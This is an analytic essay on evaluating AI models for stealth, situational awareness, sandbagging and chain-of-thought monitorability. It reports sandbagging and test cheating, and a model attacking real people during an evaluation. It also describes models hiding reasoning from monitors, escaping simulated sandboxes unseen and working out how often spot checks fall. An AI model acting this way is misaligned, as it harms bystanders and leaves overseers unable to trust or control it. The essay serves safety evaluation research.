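Google DeepMind argues that a model would need to match the best humans at stealth to do severe harm, but a model can pass a challenge by beating the better half of an ordinary group of participants. This lower pass mark makes the test more cautious, because a model that cannot beat a fairly good participant is even further from matching the best humans. The challenges should therefore give a warning some time before a model becomes dangerous.

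The size of this margin depends on whether causing severe harm requires the stealth of the best humans. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) dispute that it does in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They spent three months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument by the standards of industries such as aviation and car-making, and looked for cases in which severe harm had got past ordinary checks without skilled concealment. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

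Only the first case meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which requires losses above $1 billion, at least a hundred deaths, or thousands of casualties. Both cases were accidents. They show that ordinary checks can let through a single disastrous change, and a saboteur could try to exploit the same weakness, but we can't infer from them how often a deliberate attempt would succeed. Still, they make it hard to argue that only an exceptionally stealthy agent could cause harm on this scale. The margin is therefore smaller than the difference between a fairly good participant and the best human, but nobody has measured how much smaller.

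Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now includes a lower capability level for stealth and situational awareness, for harm that is significant but not severe. This level depends on whether a model can get round "basic oversight mechanisms". A fairly good human participant's performance may be a reasonable stand-in for it.

A more cautious reader might say that passing a single test should be enough to reject the claim that a model lacks dangerous stealth, because a real saboteur can choose the kind of deception it is good at and wait for a chance to use it. Decision sabotage looks especially worrying because an agent that can sway one decision may be able to sway another that gives it more access or weaker oversight.

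This rule would reject models with ordinary abilities. If the pass mark were set at the median person's performance, a model exactly as stealthy as that person would have about an even chance of passing each challenge. If the five results were independent, the model would pass at least one, and so be classified as dangerous, 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). Yet Google DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight usually stops people of much greater ability.

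The same calculation makes the May 2025 result less reassuring. A model with typical human stealth would pass about two of the five tests, at least if the pass mark is the human median. Such a model would be well below the best humans, but the result would be weak evidence that models cannot hide what they do. The pattern of results matters more than the total. The best models were competent at persuasion and one-step tricks but very poor at covering up over several steps. A developer could reasonably respond by limiting how far people rely on a model's unverified advice.

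The human results are also weak evidence because there are few of them. Barrett and colleagues list among the weaknesses of the argument that the human baselines are "very few and noisy", a problem Google DeepMind had already acknowledged. If ten people take a challenge, one can be about 98% confident that the median score of the wider population lies between the group's second-lowest and second-highest scores, which covers nearly the group's whole range. A different ten people might easily have produced a much higher or lower pass mark.

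A small group is even less useful for estimating how stealthy the best humans are. Ten randomly chosen people have only about a 10% chance of including anyone from the top 1% of the population, and it would take about 300 people to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, the testers wouldn't know which of the 300 that person was. They could instead recruit specialists, such as people who test companies' defences by posing as intruders, but they may not be the best at manipulating a hiring decision. A pass mark based on typical performance is therefore partly a practical choice.

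A human scale also does not capture some ways a model may differ from people. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a model might write code that no reviewer can follow, or act too fast for anyone to intervene. Such a model could evade its overseers with mediocre stealth, and none of the human comparisons would show this.

### What a failed challenge is worth

A model can fail a stealth challenge for reasons mostly unrelated to stealth. The support agent may score badly because it plans poorly, explores too little or is bad at resolving tickets. It may also fail deliberately. For each challenge, Barrett and colleagues therefore asked how much more likely Gemini 2.5 Pro's result would be if the model lacked stealth skills than if it had them.

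By this standard, they found that only two of the five challenges gave real support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth of the best humans. These were cover your tracks, which combines several skills a covert agent would need, and classifier evasion, in which the model faces an active monitor. They gave strategic rule breaking less weight because it depends so much on planning. They thought the results of oversight pattern and decision sabotage counted slightly against Google DeepMind's claim. Decision sabotage also measures persuasion at least as much as stealth, since a rater who makes the wrong choice may have been in a hurry or convinced by a bad argument.

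Counting failed challenges can overstate the evidence that a model lacks stealth. Suppose a model without stealth would fail a certain challenge 90% of the time, and a stealthy model would fail it 30% of the time because of other weaknesses. A failure then triples the odds that the model lacks stealth. Failures on two such challenges would multiply the odds by nine if they were independent. But if the same weakness in planning caused both, the second failure would add almost no evidence, and the odds would rise only about threefold. Better scaffolding might then fix that one weakness and turn both failures into passes.

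Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably match the stealth of the best humans on these tasks. They thought the results only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They did not put numbers on these judgements because they considered them too subjective.

Google DeepMind is concerned about sabotage of code, research and decisions, but only the hiring challenge directly resembles one of these. A personal assistant who makes someone miss a meeting needs some of the same skills as an engineer who plants a flaw in a program, but the engineer must also know which flaws a reviewer is likely to overlook. Google DeepMind has conceded that the results may not carry over to code or research sabotage because the settings are so different. If decision sabotage was the challenge missing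 from Gemini 3 Pro's results, those results leave out the challenge that most closely matches a feared harm.

### Tests of sabotage itself

An outside evaluator, which Google DeepMind does not name, has tested Gemini 3 Pro for one of the missing harms. In the scenario, as Google DeepMind describes it, a scheming model does AI research on its own and uses that position to sabotage work on its successors. The evaluator found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at such sabotage than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed when the sabotage took several complex steps. It judged the model unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe this way while working inside the company without human help, and Google DeepMind's own specialists agreed. The company published no scores from these tests, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was.

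The evaluator saw an improvement where Google DeepMind's stealth challenges had shown none, but both findings can be right. To sabotage research covertly, a model must be able to carry out the sabotage as well as hide it, and a model that is better at research is likely to be better at sabotaging it. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled the scores of the Gemini 2.5 models on two of its machine-learning engineering tasks. In the invented stationery test, suppose the assistant gets the green pens onto the order more often while the reviewer remains just as likely to notice them. Its covert success rate would rise even though it was no better at hiding the pens.

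A model's trouble with long sequences of steps could also disappear quickly. Suppose a sabotage attempt has six independent stages and the model must complete them all. If it succeeds at each stage 80% of the time, it completes the whole attempt 26% of the time. At 90% per stage the figure is 53%, and at 95% it is 74%. A moderate improvement at each stage can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, so a developer that tests a new model only occasionally may miss the change. The evaluator's phrase "does not consistently succeed" could also describe a model that succeeds fairly often.

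Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* uses three sabotage tests in a similar argument. The first, SHADE-Arena, is a set of tasks in which an agent pursues a hidden harmful objective alongside ordinary work. The second tests whether a model can covertly hold back on research, and the third tests its strategies for subverting oversight. Anthropic cites these tests as evidence that the model's deception capabilities were weak on complex tasks, but says it lacked high confidence in its elicitation, which makes any low scores weaker evidence.

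The two companies' results are not directly comparable. The share of runs in which an agent finishes its side task unseen depends on how good the monitor is, while Google DeepMind's count depends on how good the human participants were. A proper comparison would require the same tasks, scaffolding and overseer for all the models. Google DeepMind published its challenges, which lets other evaluators make this comparison but also means that future models may see the challenges in their training data.

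### From the test to a real deployment

Each challenge has one fixed kind of oversight, but real oversight varies between teams and even from day to day, so a model that fails against an attentive overseer might succeed against an overworked one. Google DeepMind accepts that companies may oversee AI less closely than they oversee people, for instance to save money.

An agent's chance of finishing a side task also depends on how many suspicious outputs its overseer tolerates. In classifier evasion, a third suspicious output ended the run. Suppose that an agent must produce 20 outputs, each with a 10% chance of looking suspicious. It would have a 12% chance of finishing if the first suspicious output ended the run and a 68% chance if the third did, even though it would be equally stealthy in both cases.

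Real oversight can also be stricter than the oversight in the tests. In the transcript where Gemini 3 Pro weighed up its two strikes, the model stated its secret goal outright, so a monitor that read its chain of thought would probably have caught it even if its outputs looked innocent. A company with better monitoring than the challenge's may therefore be safer than the scores suggest.

The agent a company deploys may also differ from the one in the test. Barrett and colleagues point out that a deployed agent's prompts, memory, tools and permissions can make up for abilities the model lacks. Someone may give the agent documents that describe how the company monitors it, or access it would otherwise have to obtain by stealth. To account for these additions, evaluators would have to test the whole deployed system and repeat the test whenever the system changes.

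Long deployments give an agent time to learn about its overseers. If spot checks fall on one ticket in ten, an agent that handles only ten tickets has about a 35% chance of seeing no check and may wrongly conclude that there are none. After several hundred tickets, it could estimate the rate quite accurately. The support agent challenge is the suite's main test of long-term strategy, but it is far shorter than a months-long job. More time also helps the overseers, who collect more evidence and can compare recent work with old, and a short test cannot show whether they or the agent would gain more.

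The challenges also test one agent at a time, while a company may run thousands of copies of the same model. Barrett and colleagues note that each copy might have narrow permissions, but together the copies could have nearly the access of an administrator of the whole network. If they could communicate, they could coordinate actions that no single copy could carry out. Companies designed much of their oversight with a lone dishonest employee in mind. Copies of a model are also more alike than employees are, so if one copy can exploit a blind spot, the others can too.

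A low stealth score is less reassuring when many copies of a model are running, even if the copies don't cooperate. A model that completes a side task unseen in only 1% of attempts would fail any stealth challenge. But if reviewers treat each discovery as an ordinary mistake and let the other copies carry on, about ten of 1,000 independent attempts will succeed.

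## Tests of whether a model understands its deployment and recognises a test

A model that doesn't know a check exists can get past it only by luck. In the stationery example, an assistant that doesn't know about the reviewer has no reason to make the green pens look like an ordinary request. Knowing where oversight is weak helps even more. In the earlier calculation, an agent that was equally likely to land in a monitored or unmonitored place had about an even chance of completing 300 actions unseen. If it can tell the two apart and acts only in unmonitored places, it avoids being caught but gives up half its opportunities.

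Google DeepMind therefore tests situational awareness alongside stealth. But a model that can work out how people oversee it may also work out that the office, the reviewer and the pens are part of a test, which makes its score hard to interpret.

### Eleven challenges without a hint

The suite by Phuong and colleagues contains eleven situational awareness challenges, meant to test whether a model can reason about itself as a program running in a particular setting and whether it will change that setting when its task requires it. One challenge gives the agent a calculator that returns wrong answers. Two others, "read logs" and "approved directories", concern the records and file locations in its environment.

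In the "Max Tokens" challenge, the agent's configuration lets it write only a few tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, but its task needs a much longer answer. The agent must notice that its output is cut short, trace this to its own configuration and change the setting. The instructions don't mention the limit. If they did, the challenge would measure whether the model can edit a file on request, which coding agents do routinely. Google DeepMind also has an easier version, in which the prompt tells the agent to edit its configuration, but excludes it from the reported scores.

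Because of this omission, the challenges measure a mixture of capability and propensity. The stealth challenges order the model to pursue a hidden goal, but the agent in "Max Tokens" is not told to change its own settings. A model that sees the limit but decides it shouldn't change it will fail, and its restraint will be scored as a lack of awareness.

In May 2025 the most capable models each passed 2 of the 11 challenges, though not all the same two. Between them, the models passed three challenges, rarely solved another two, and never solved the remaining six. Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 that November. It did clearly better than the Gemini 2.5 models on "read logs" and "approved directories" and scored about the same on the rest. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a further improvement in February 2026.

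The models of May 2025 often failed because they didn't notice the limitation, which is a real gap in awareness. In other cases they didn't attempt the change that would have removed the limitation. This may only be a habit, since most of the work people give models doesn't call for changing their own settings. A different prompt or a little more training might remove the habit.

A transcript from the faulty calculator challenge shows another way to fail. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the calculator was wrong and considered repairing it. It then reasoned that in "these environments" one usually keeps to the tool provided, because a later check may depend on it. A model that acted on this reasoning would leave the fault alone because it had recognised an artificial task, and it could score badly on situational awareness even though recognising the task shows considerable awareness.

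### Reading the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read the model's chain of thought and count the runs in which it mentions being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in a joint study in September 2025. During one experimental training run at OpenAI, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

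Models learn to recognise tests partly through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview of the research, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini voiced more awareness of being tested after ordinary reinforcement learning, and Anthropic saw a steady rise in awareness while it trained Claude Opus 4.5. A likely reason is that the training tasks are artificial and graded, so a model that guesses how it will be graded earns more reward.

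Rates in late 2026 were much higher. In one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure includes runs in which the model raised the possibility and then dismissed it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

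Google DeepMind published no such rate for Gemini 3 Pro, but it published extracts from its tests. In the "cover your tracks" challenge, the agent sent an email at six in the morning and found it stamped eight o'clock. It put this down to a possible "simulation artifact" and carried on without mentioning it. In the customer support challenge, it considered whether the reviewer was another language model that it could manipulate. The company also found signs of awareness in records of the model's training. In one, the model suspected that a long conversation existed only to check whether it remembered the first instruction. In another, it wrote "My trust in reality is fading" when faced with a situation that seemed impossible.

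Such counts need to be compared with ordinary use, because a model that suspects a test everywhere hasn't learned to recognise one. In November 2026, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, made this comparison for six models by matching cases from a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models voiced awareness of a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. The models could tell the two apart fairly well, but they also raised many false alarms.

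### What the reasoning leaves out

A model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic looked for this with a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words. According to the newsletter post *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, the company's models showed unspoken signs of suspicion in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, compared with less than 1% of normal use. In a scenario about blackmail, the translated activity of Claude Opus 4.6 described a situation constructed to manipulate it, but its written reasoning showed no suspicion.

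Changes in how a model writes can also change how often it comments on testing. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more of these comments than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mostly to more frequent refusals and new wording for them, and much less to a change in how the model reasons about tests. A fall in the count could also mislead. The overview of evaluation awareness notes that Anthropic accidentally trained Mythos and Opus 4.7 against their chains of thought, which may have taught them to produce reasoning that looks good to a monitor. If so, they would mention tests less often but recognise them just as well.

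Evaluators can also ask the model directly whether it is being tested, and they can mark its answers right or wrong because they know which cases are tests. AISI examined whether models could tell records of simulated work from records of real programming sessions by its own staff. It also ran tasks from the real sessions in the simulation. If a model still recognises the simulation when the task is real, something in the simulated environment other than the task must be giving it away.

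A direct question suggests the idea of a test to the model, however, so the answers don't show how often it would have considered the idea unprompted. The model also may not act on its answer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, tried to attack real people unconnected with the task. In re-creations of the evaluation, the model often went ahead even where, if asked, it said that the attack would harm real people.

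The third method examines the model's internal activity and sometimes alters it. Anthropic gives an investigator tools for reading that activity, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is compatible with AISI's 96% for the same model because the two organisations used different tests, and a model can easily consider a possibility without acting on it.

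Reading a model's internal activity can show only that its awareness of a test correlates with its behaviour. To test whether the awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic suppresses the internal patterns associated with it and observes whether the model acts differently, as Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. It is hard to know what the researchers have suppressed, because a pattern that accompanies the thought of a test may also accompany the thought of fiction or of a trick, and the model may also represent the thought of a test in places they did not suppress. Anthropic calls its measures imperfect in its 2026 Risk Report, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand their monitoring better, than researchers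 believe.

### Awareness can push a result either way

A joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI supports the expectation that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. When the researchers edited the models' reasoning, removing the thought of a test increased covert actions and adding it reduced them, as The Decoder reports in *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. The study was meant to show that a new kind of training made models less deceptive. The training greatly reduced covert actions, but it also made the models mention tests more often, so some of the improvement may occur only in tests.

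Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite. Their test measured whether models respect warnings, and all six models scored lower in it than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised a test. When a model guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that it should resist malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, probably because a warning can look like such an instruction. Harder cases may have produced both the wrong guesses and the failures, and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

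OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, concludes that evaluation awareness can make a company overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them, but it was a poor guide to how often any one of them would ignore a warning.

Suspecting a test can also make a model reckless, because it may reason that harm to simulated people doesn't count. In AISI's re-creations, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. The researchers then rewrote the summary of its work to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, and the rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The belief in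 a simulation looks more like an excuse for finishing the task than a considered judgement. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. I think they are right, partly because models sometimes mistake real use for a test, so a model that misbehaves whenever it suspects one will sometimes do so with real people.

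None of this would matter much if models behaved the same whether or not they suspected a test. Cheema calls this property evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Claude may point out that a situation looks like a test, but should act as if the consequences could be real. The 43% figure suggests that Mythos 5.2 falls short of this. Cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for awareness, even if they know it is common.

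### Three explanations for a low stealth score

Suppose the assistant never gets the pens past the reviewer in a hundred runs of the stationery test. Its score is zero whether it is unable to, is sandbagging so that people think it harmless, or makes only a half-hearted attempt because it dislikes deceiving the reviewer.

According to Anthropic's Risk Report, a model might underperform because it is unwilling to behave dishonestly, or for misaligned reasons, such as improving its chances of release or reducing the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct a model to underperform.

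The explanations have very different consequences for safety. A model that is unable to hide what it does cannot do so for anyone, at least until someone gives it better tools or training. Reluctance also protects people, but a different prompt, or further training by someone who has obtained the weights, may remove it. Sandbagging offers no protection, because it would mean that the model had the skill and had already used it on the evaluators.

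Open refusals are the easiest case because evaluators can see them and count them separately, which is harder when a model only pretends to try. In one AISI test of escape from a simulated enclosure, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. AISI excluded those runs and reported that 45% of the remaining attempts succeeded without raising an alarm. If AISI had counted refusals as failures, the figure would have been 16%, and a reader might have mistaken the model's unwillingness for inability.

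Even a modest chance of sandbagging greatly weakens the evidence from failed challenges. In the earlier example, a model without stealth failed a challenge 90% of the time and a stealthy one failed it 30% of the time, so a failure tripled the odds that the model lacked stealth. If there is a 20% chance that a stealthy model would sandbag and fail every challenge, it fails a given challenge with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%, and a failure only about doubles the odds. A stealthy model also has at least a 20% chance of failing every challenge, however many there are, so no number of failures can raise the odds more than fivefold.

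Evaluators can only tell the explanations apart by changing something and seeing how the model responds.

| Reason for the low score | If evaluators train the model on correct solutions | If the model doesn't suspect a test |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Score rises slowly | Score stays about the same |
| Sandbagging | Score may jump | Score rises |
| Reluctance | Score may jump, if the training overcomes the reluctance | Score stays about the same |

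High scores are more trustworthy than low ones, since a model cannot succeed at something it is unable to do. But a model that exploits a fault in the task may appear to have an ability it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

### The checks in use and their limits

Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging on Gemini 3 Pro in every risk area it assessed. For AI research and misalignment, staff also read transcripts. They found several in which the model showed that it knew it was in an artificial environment, but none in which it underperformed for that reason. The word "sandbag" appears in the transcript where Gemini 3 Pro weighed up its two strikes, but there it refers to caution within the scenario, not to hiding its ability from Google DeepMind. A search for the word would have wrongly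 flagged that transcript, and would also miss a model that failed on purpose without writing about it.

Making tests more realistic aims to reduce models' suspicion that they are being tested. AISI adapted Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing framework, to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company. It found that models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this simulation than in Petri itself. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure.

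Realism is hard to maintain because a single mistake, such as an email stamped two hours ahead, can reveal the simulation to the model. OpenAI warns that a setting which convinces one generation of models may look plainly artificial to the next. Even a simulation based on real conversations can fail if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. Hiding the identity of the testers is also difficult. In April 2026 AISI described a test in which it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment and took steps to hide the agent's location from it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

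Tests can be useful without fooling the model every time. If a model considers the possibility of a test in 96% of runs, then in a thousand runs there are 40 in which it doesn't. Suppose it sandbags whenever it suspects a test, and otherwise shows its real skill in one run out of ten. The chance that it looks weak in all 40 runs where it suspects nothing is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. Evaluators could compare these runs with the rest and would probably notice the difference. This works only if they can correctly identify the 40 runs from the model's written reasoning, and the findings on unspoken awareness make that doubtful.

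To check whether a model is holding back, evaluators can also fine-tune it on a few correct solutions and test it again. A model that lacks the skill should improve slowly, since a few examples can't teach it much, whereas one that was holding back may improve at once. However, a model can also improve quickly because it fell just short of the skill and needed only a little training. Evaluators also need correct solutions to train on, and for stealth tests this means teaching the model to deceive its overseers, so they have to keep the resulting model under close control. Outside evaluators may not have the access needed to fine-tune a model, as ARC found with GPT-4.

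It isn't obvious which check evaluators should rely on. In December 2025, AISI compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, where one team prepares models that hide something and another tries to identify them. Researchers can check each method's results because the first team knows which models are sandbagging. But these models sandbag because researchers made them do so, and a model that started sandbagging on its own might leave different traces.

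### Fooling the test with the ability it measures

A model good enough at stealth and situational awareness could use them to deliberately score low on tests of those abilities. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems that people cannot fully trust, argues that if models often know when they are being audited and can then strategically conceal misalignment, auditors shouldn't expect to catch even a model with coherent misaligned goals. Redwood suggests measuring the abilities that such concealment requires and placing less trust in the audit when those abilities are strong. But a model that had them could hide them from these measurements too.

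This circularity is less of a problem than it looks, because models acquire these abilities gradually. Nobody seriously suspects that the models of early 2023 were faking their incompetence. If each generation is only somewhat better than the last, the first one with a skill worth hiding will probably hide it badly. Evaluators must test often enough to catch models at that stage, because abilities can grow quickly between tests. Claude's scores, for example, jumped in the replication experiments by Air and colleagues.

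Concealment is also hard to keep up over many runs. Gemini 3 Pro made 50 attempts at each of 15 stealth and situational awareness challenges, or 750 runs. If a sandbagging model gave itself away in 1% of runs, independently, its chance of getting through all 750 without a slip would be about 1 in 1,900. But people have to notice the slip, and if they read only 50 of the transcripts, there is about a 61% chance that none of those contains one. The calculation also would not apply to a model that has learned never to write down its thoughts about sandbagging, because it would not slip at random.

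In a March 2026 study, researchers at OpenAI and several universities tested whether 13 models could alter their written reasoning on instruction while solving problems, for instance by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. By December AISI had found that newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. Sandbagging therefore looks much easier to hide on a short task than on a long one. Researchers in both studies told the models to control their reasoning, so the results don't show how often models would do it unasked.

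Taylor, an AISI researcher who studies monitorability, gave his personal view that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, and can usually find hidden goals that researchers have built into models. But he thinks overseers may be playing on "easy-mode" today, chiefly because models will get better at subversion and situational awareness and will take on work that people find harder to understand.

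## Measurements of how well monitors can follow a model

A stealth score depends on the monitor as much as on the model, so evaluators can also measure how much of a model's misbehaviour a given monitor catches. According to METR (2026), companies can use the results to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs, and researchers can use them to learn what makes some systems easier to monitor than others.

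AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This definition is broad enough to include honest mistakes. Most measurements are narrower, because researchers pick one kind of misbehaviour and one monitor and count what the monitor finds.

### Catch rate and false alarms

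Judging a monitor requires both its catch rate, the share of bad episodes it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of innocent episodes it flags. In the stationery table, the reviewer objected to 50 of the 70 orders that contained green pens, a catch rate of 71%, and to 6 of the 30 that didn't, a false alarm rate of 20%.

OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying its catch rate by the share of innocent episodes it lets through. The stationery reviewer scores 0.71 × 0.80, or about 0.57. A reviewer who objects to every order, or who approves every order, scores 0, and one who tosses a coin scores 0.25.

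This product is convenient for comparing models, but it obscures something that matters to the people who answer the alerts. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions, 100 of them bad, and can choose between two monitors.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 99% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 10% |
| Product | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Bad sessions caught | 90 | 99 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 99,990 |

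The monitors have the same score, but B catches nine more bad sessions and raises about 90,000 more false alarms. Even with A, fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week from monitoring of internal coding agents. Automated layers must therefore discard nearly all the false alarms before anyone reads them, and each layer can also discard a real alert.

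Testers must also know which episodes were bad, which can be hard to establish in a long agent run. If a set has equal numbers of bad and innocent episodes and testers mislabel 5% of each, a perfect monitor scores only about 0.90, because it loses points whenever it disagrees with a wrong label.

*Monitoring Monitorability* uses three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the change influenced the model. In a process test, the monitor has to work out how the model reached its answer. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to determine whether the finished work has a certain property, such as a completed side task. The paper found that the leading models of its time were "generally—but not perfectly" monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were typically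 easier to monitor.

Such tests can cover only the misbehaviour that researchers manage to produce. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) points out that it is hard to get a model to show how well it could deliberately evade a monitor. Researchers therefore also measure how much a model can work out without writing it down and how far it can control what it does write, since evasion would draw on both abilities.

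### Working things out without writing

Reading a model's reasoning is useful largely because the model needs to write it out to solve hard problems. Without this chain of thought, it will usually fail at them, though it can answer easy problems directly. As models become able to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, they can do more planning that no reader will see.

AISI's report of 2 December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, measured how well models solve mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested earlier reached only about 6 minutes. These times measure how hard a problem is for a person, not how long the model takes.

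This is nearly a sevenfold increase, but it applies to self-contained mathematics problems. An agent planning to sabotage a project would need facts about the project, which it could get only by opening files and running commands, and those actions leave traces. It is unknown whether a model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing out its reasoning can also do 40 minutes of scheming that way. The safer inference is that overseers can no longer assume a moderately difficult plan will appear in the reasoning text.

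Astra's silent work extends beyond mathematics. In OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes wrote much less when told that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings consisted of tool calls alone, with no reasoning text. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would have had no text to examine in those cases.

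Models seem to acquire the ability to reason without a chain of thought as a by-product of ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that they do this better when their initial training leaves them with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text more accurately. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Since better prediction is the main aim of initial training, developers can't easily avoid this side effect.

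### Controlling what appears in the reasoning

A model's controllability score is the share of cases in which it obeys an instruction about its own reasoning while solving a problem. In CoT-Control, the March 2026 study of 13 models, none scored above 15.4%. OpenAI took this as fairly good news and described the reasoning of current models as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

Six months later OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on more than 13,000 tasks of this kind. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Financial Express reports. GPT-5.6 Sol followed it 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. These three figures are easier to compare with one another than with the March results because they cover the same range of lengths.

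Longer reasoning is harder for a model to control because it has to keep control throughout. If Astra had an independent 60.9% chance of success over each 1,000 tokens, it would succeed over 10,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. The real decline is probably slower, because a model that has followed an instruction so far is likely to be good at following that one. Still, the calculation is consistent with AISI's finding that even recent models lose control when their reasoning is very long.

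An overall controllability score can exaggerate the danger, because some kinds of control don't hide anything. A model that writes its reasoning in capital letters on request has controlled its chain of thought, but a monitor can read it just as well. *The First Few Tokens Matter* separates the ability to suppress content from the abilities to add content and change style. Models that were better at adding content or changing style were mostly easier to monitor, and only suppression was sometimes associated with lower monitorability. Astra's 60.9% would therefore be more informative if OpenAI reported suppression separately.

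Controllability also seems to pass from one model to another. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle found that models of Astra's class became more controllable during reinforcement learning. The study also found that student models became more controllable when researchers fine-tuned them on the reasoning of a more controllable teacher. A developer that trains its next model on text from the current one may therefore pass the trait on unintentionally.

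*Controllable Chains of Thought* reports a similar accident in its experiments. Researchers trained models to adopt a persona, which a developer might plausibly do for harmless reasons, and the models then revealed less in their reasoning, although nothing in the training had rewarded them for concealment or for evading a monitor. The researchers also studied remedies, including prompts that asked for transparency. If ordinary training can have this effect, a ban on training models to evade monitors is not enough to keep them monitorable, and developers would have to measure monitorability again after each stage of training.

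Legibility, a separate property of the chain of thought, is whether a reader can understand the text. In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported legibility of 99.98% and 99.85% for Gemini 3 Pro. Clear text can still leave out the plan a monitor needs to see, so a model's monitorability can fall while it remains almost perfectly legible. The figures are useful mainly as a baseline for detecting a drift towards private shorthand or gibberish.

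### Escapes past a monitor that sees only actions

If a model can plan without writing its plan down, the monitor has to rely on the model's actions. AISI tested this kind of monitoring by telling models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that restricts what an agent can reach and do. The monitor was given the model's actions but not its reasoning.

In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, according to 凤凰网. The share was below 15% for the models tested before it and 32% for the newest model in the tests, which AISI identifies only by a code name. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, so the 45% figure does not describe the product customers use.

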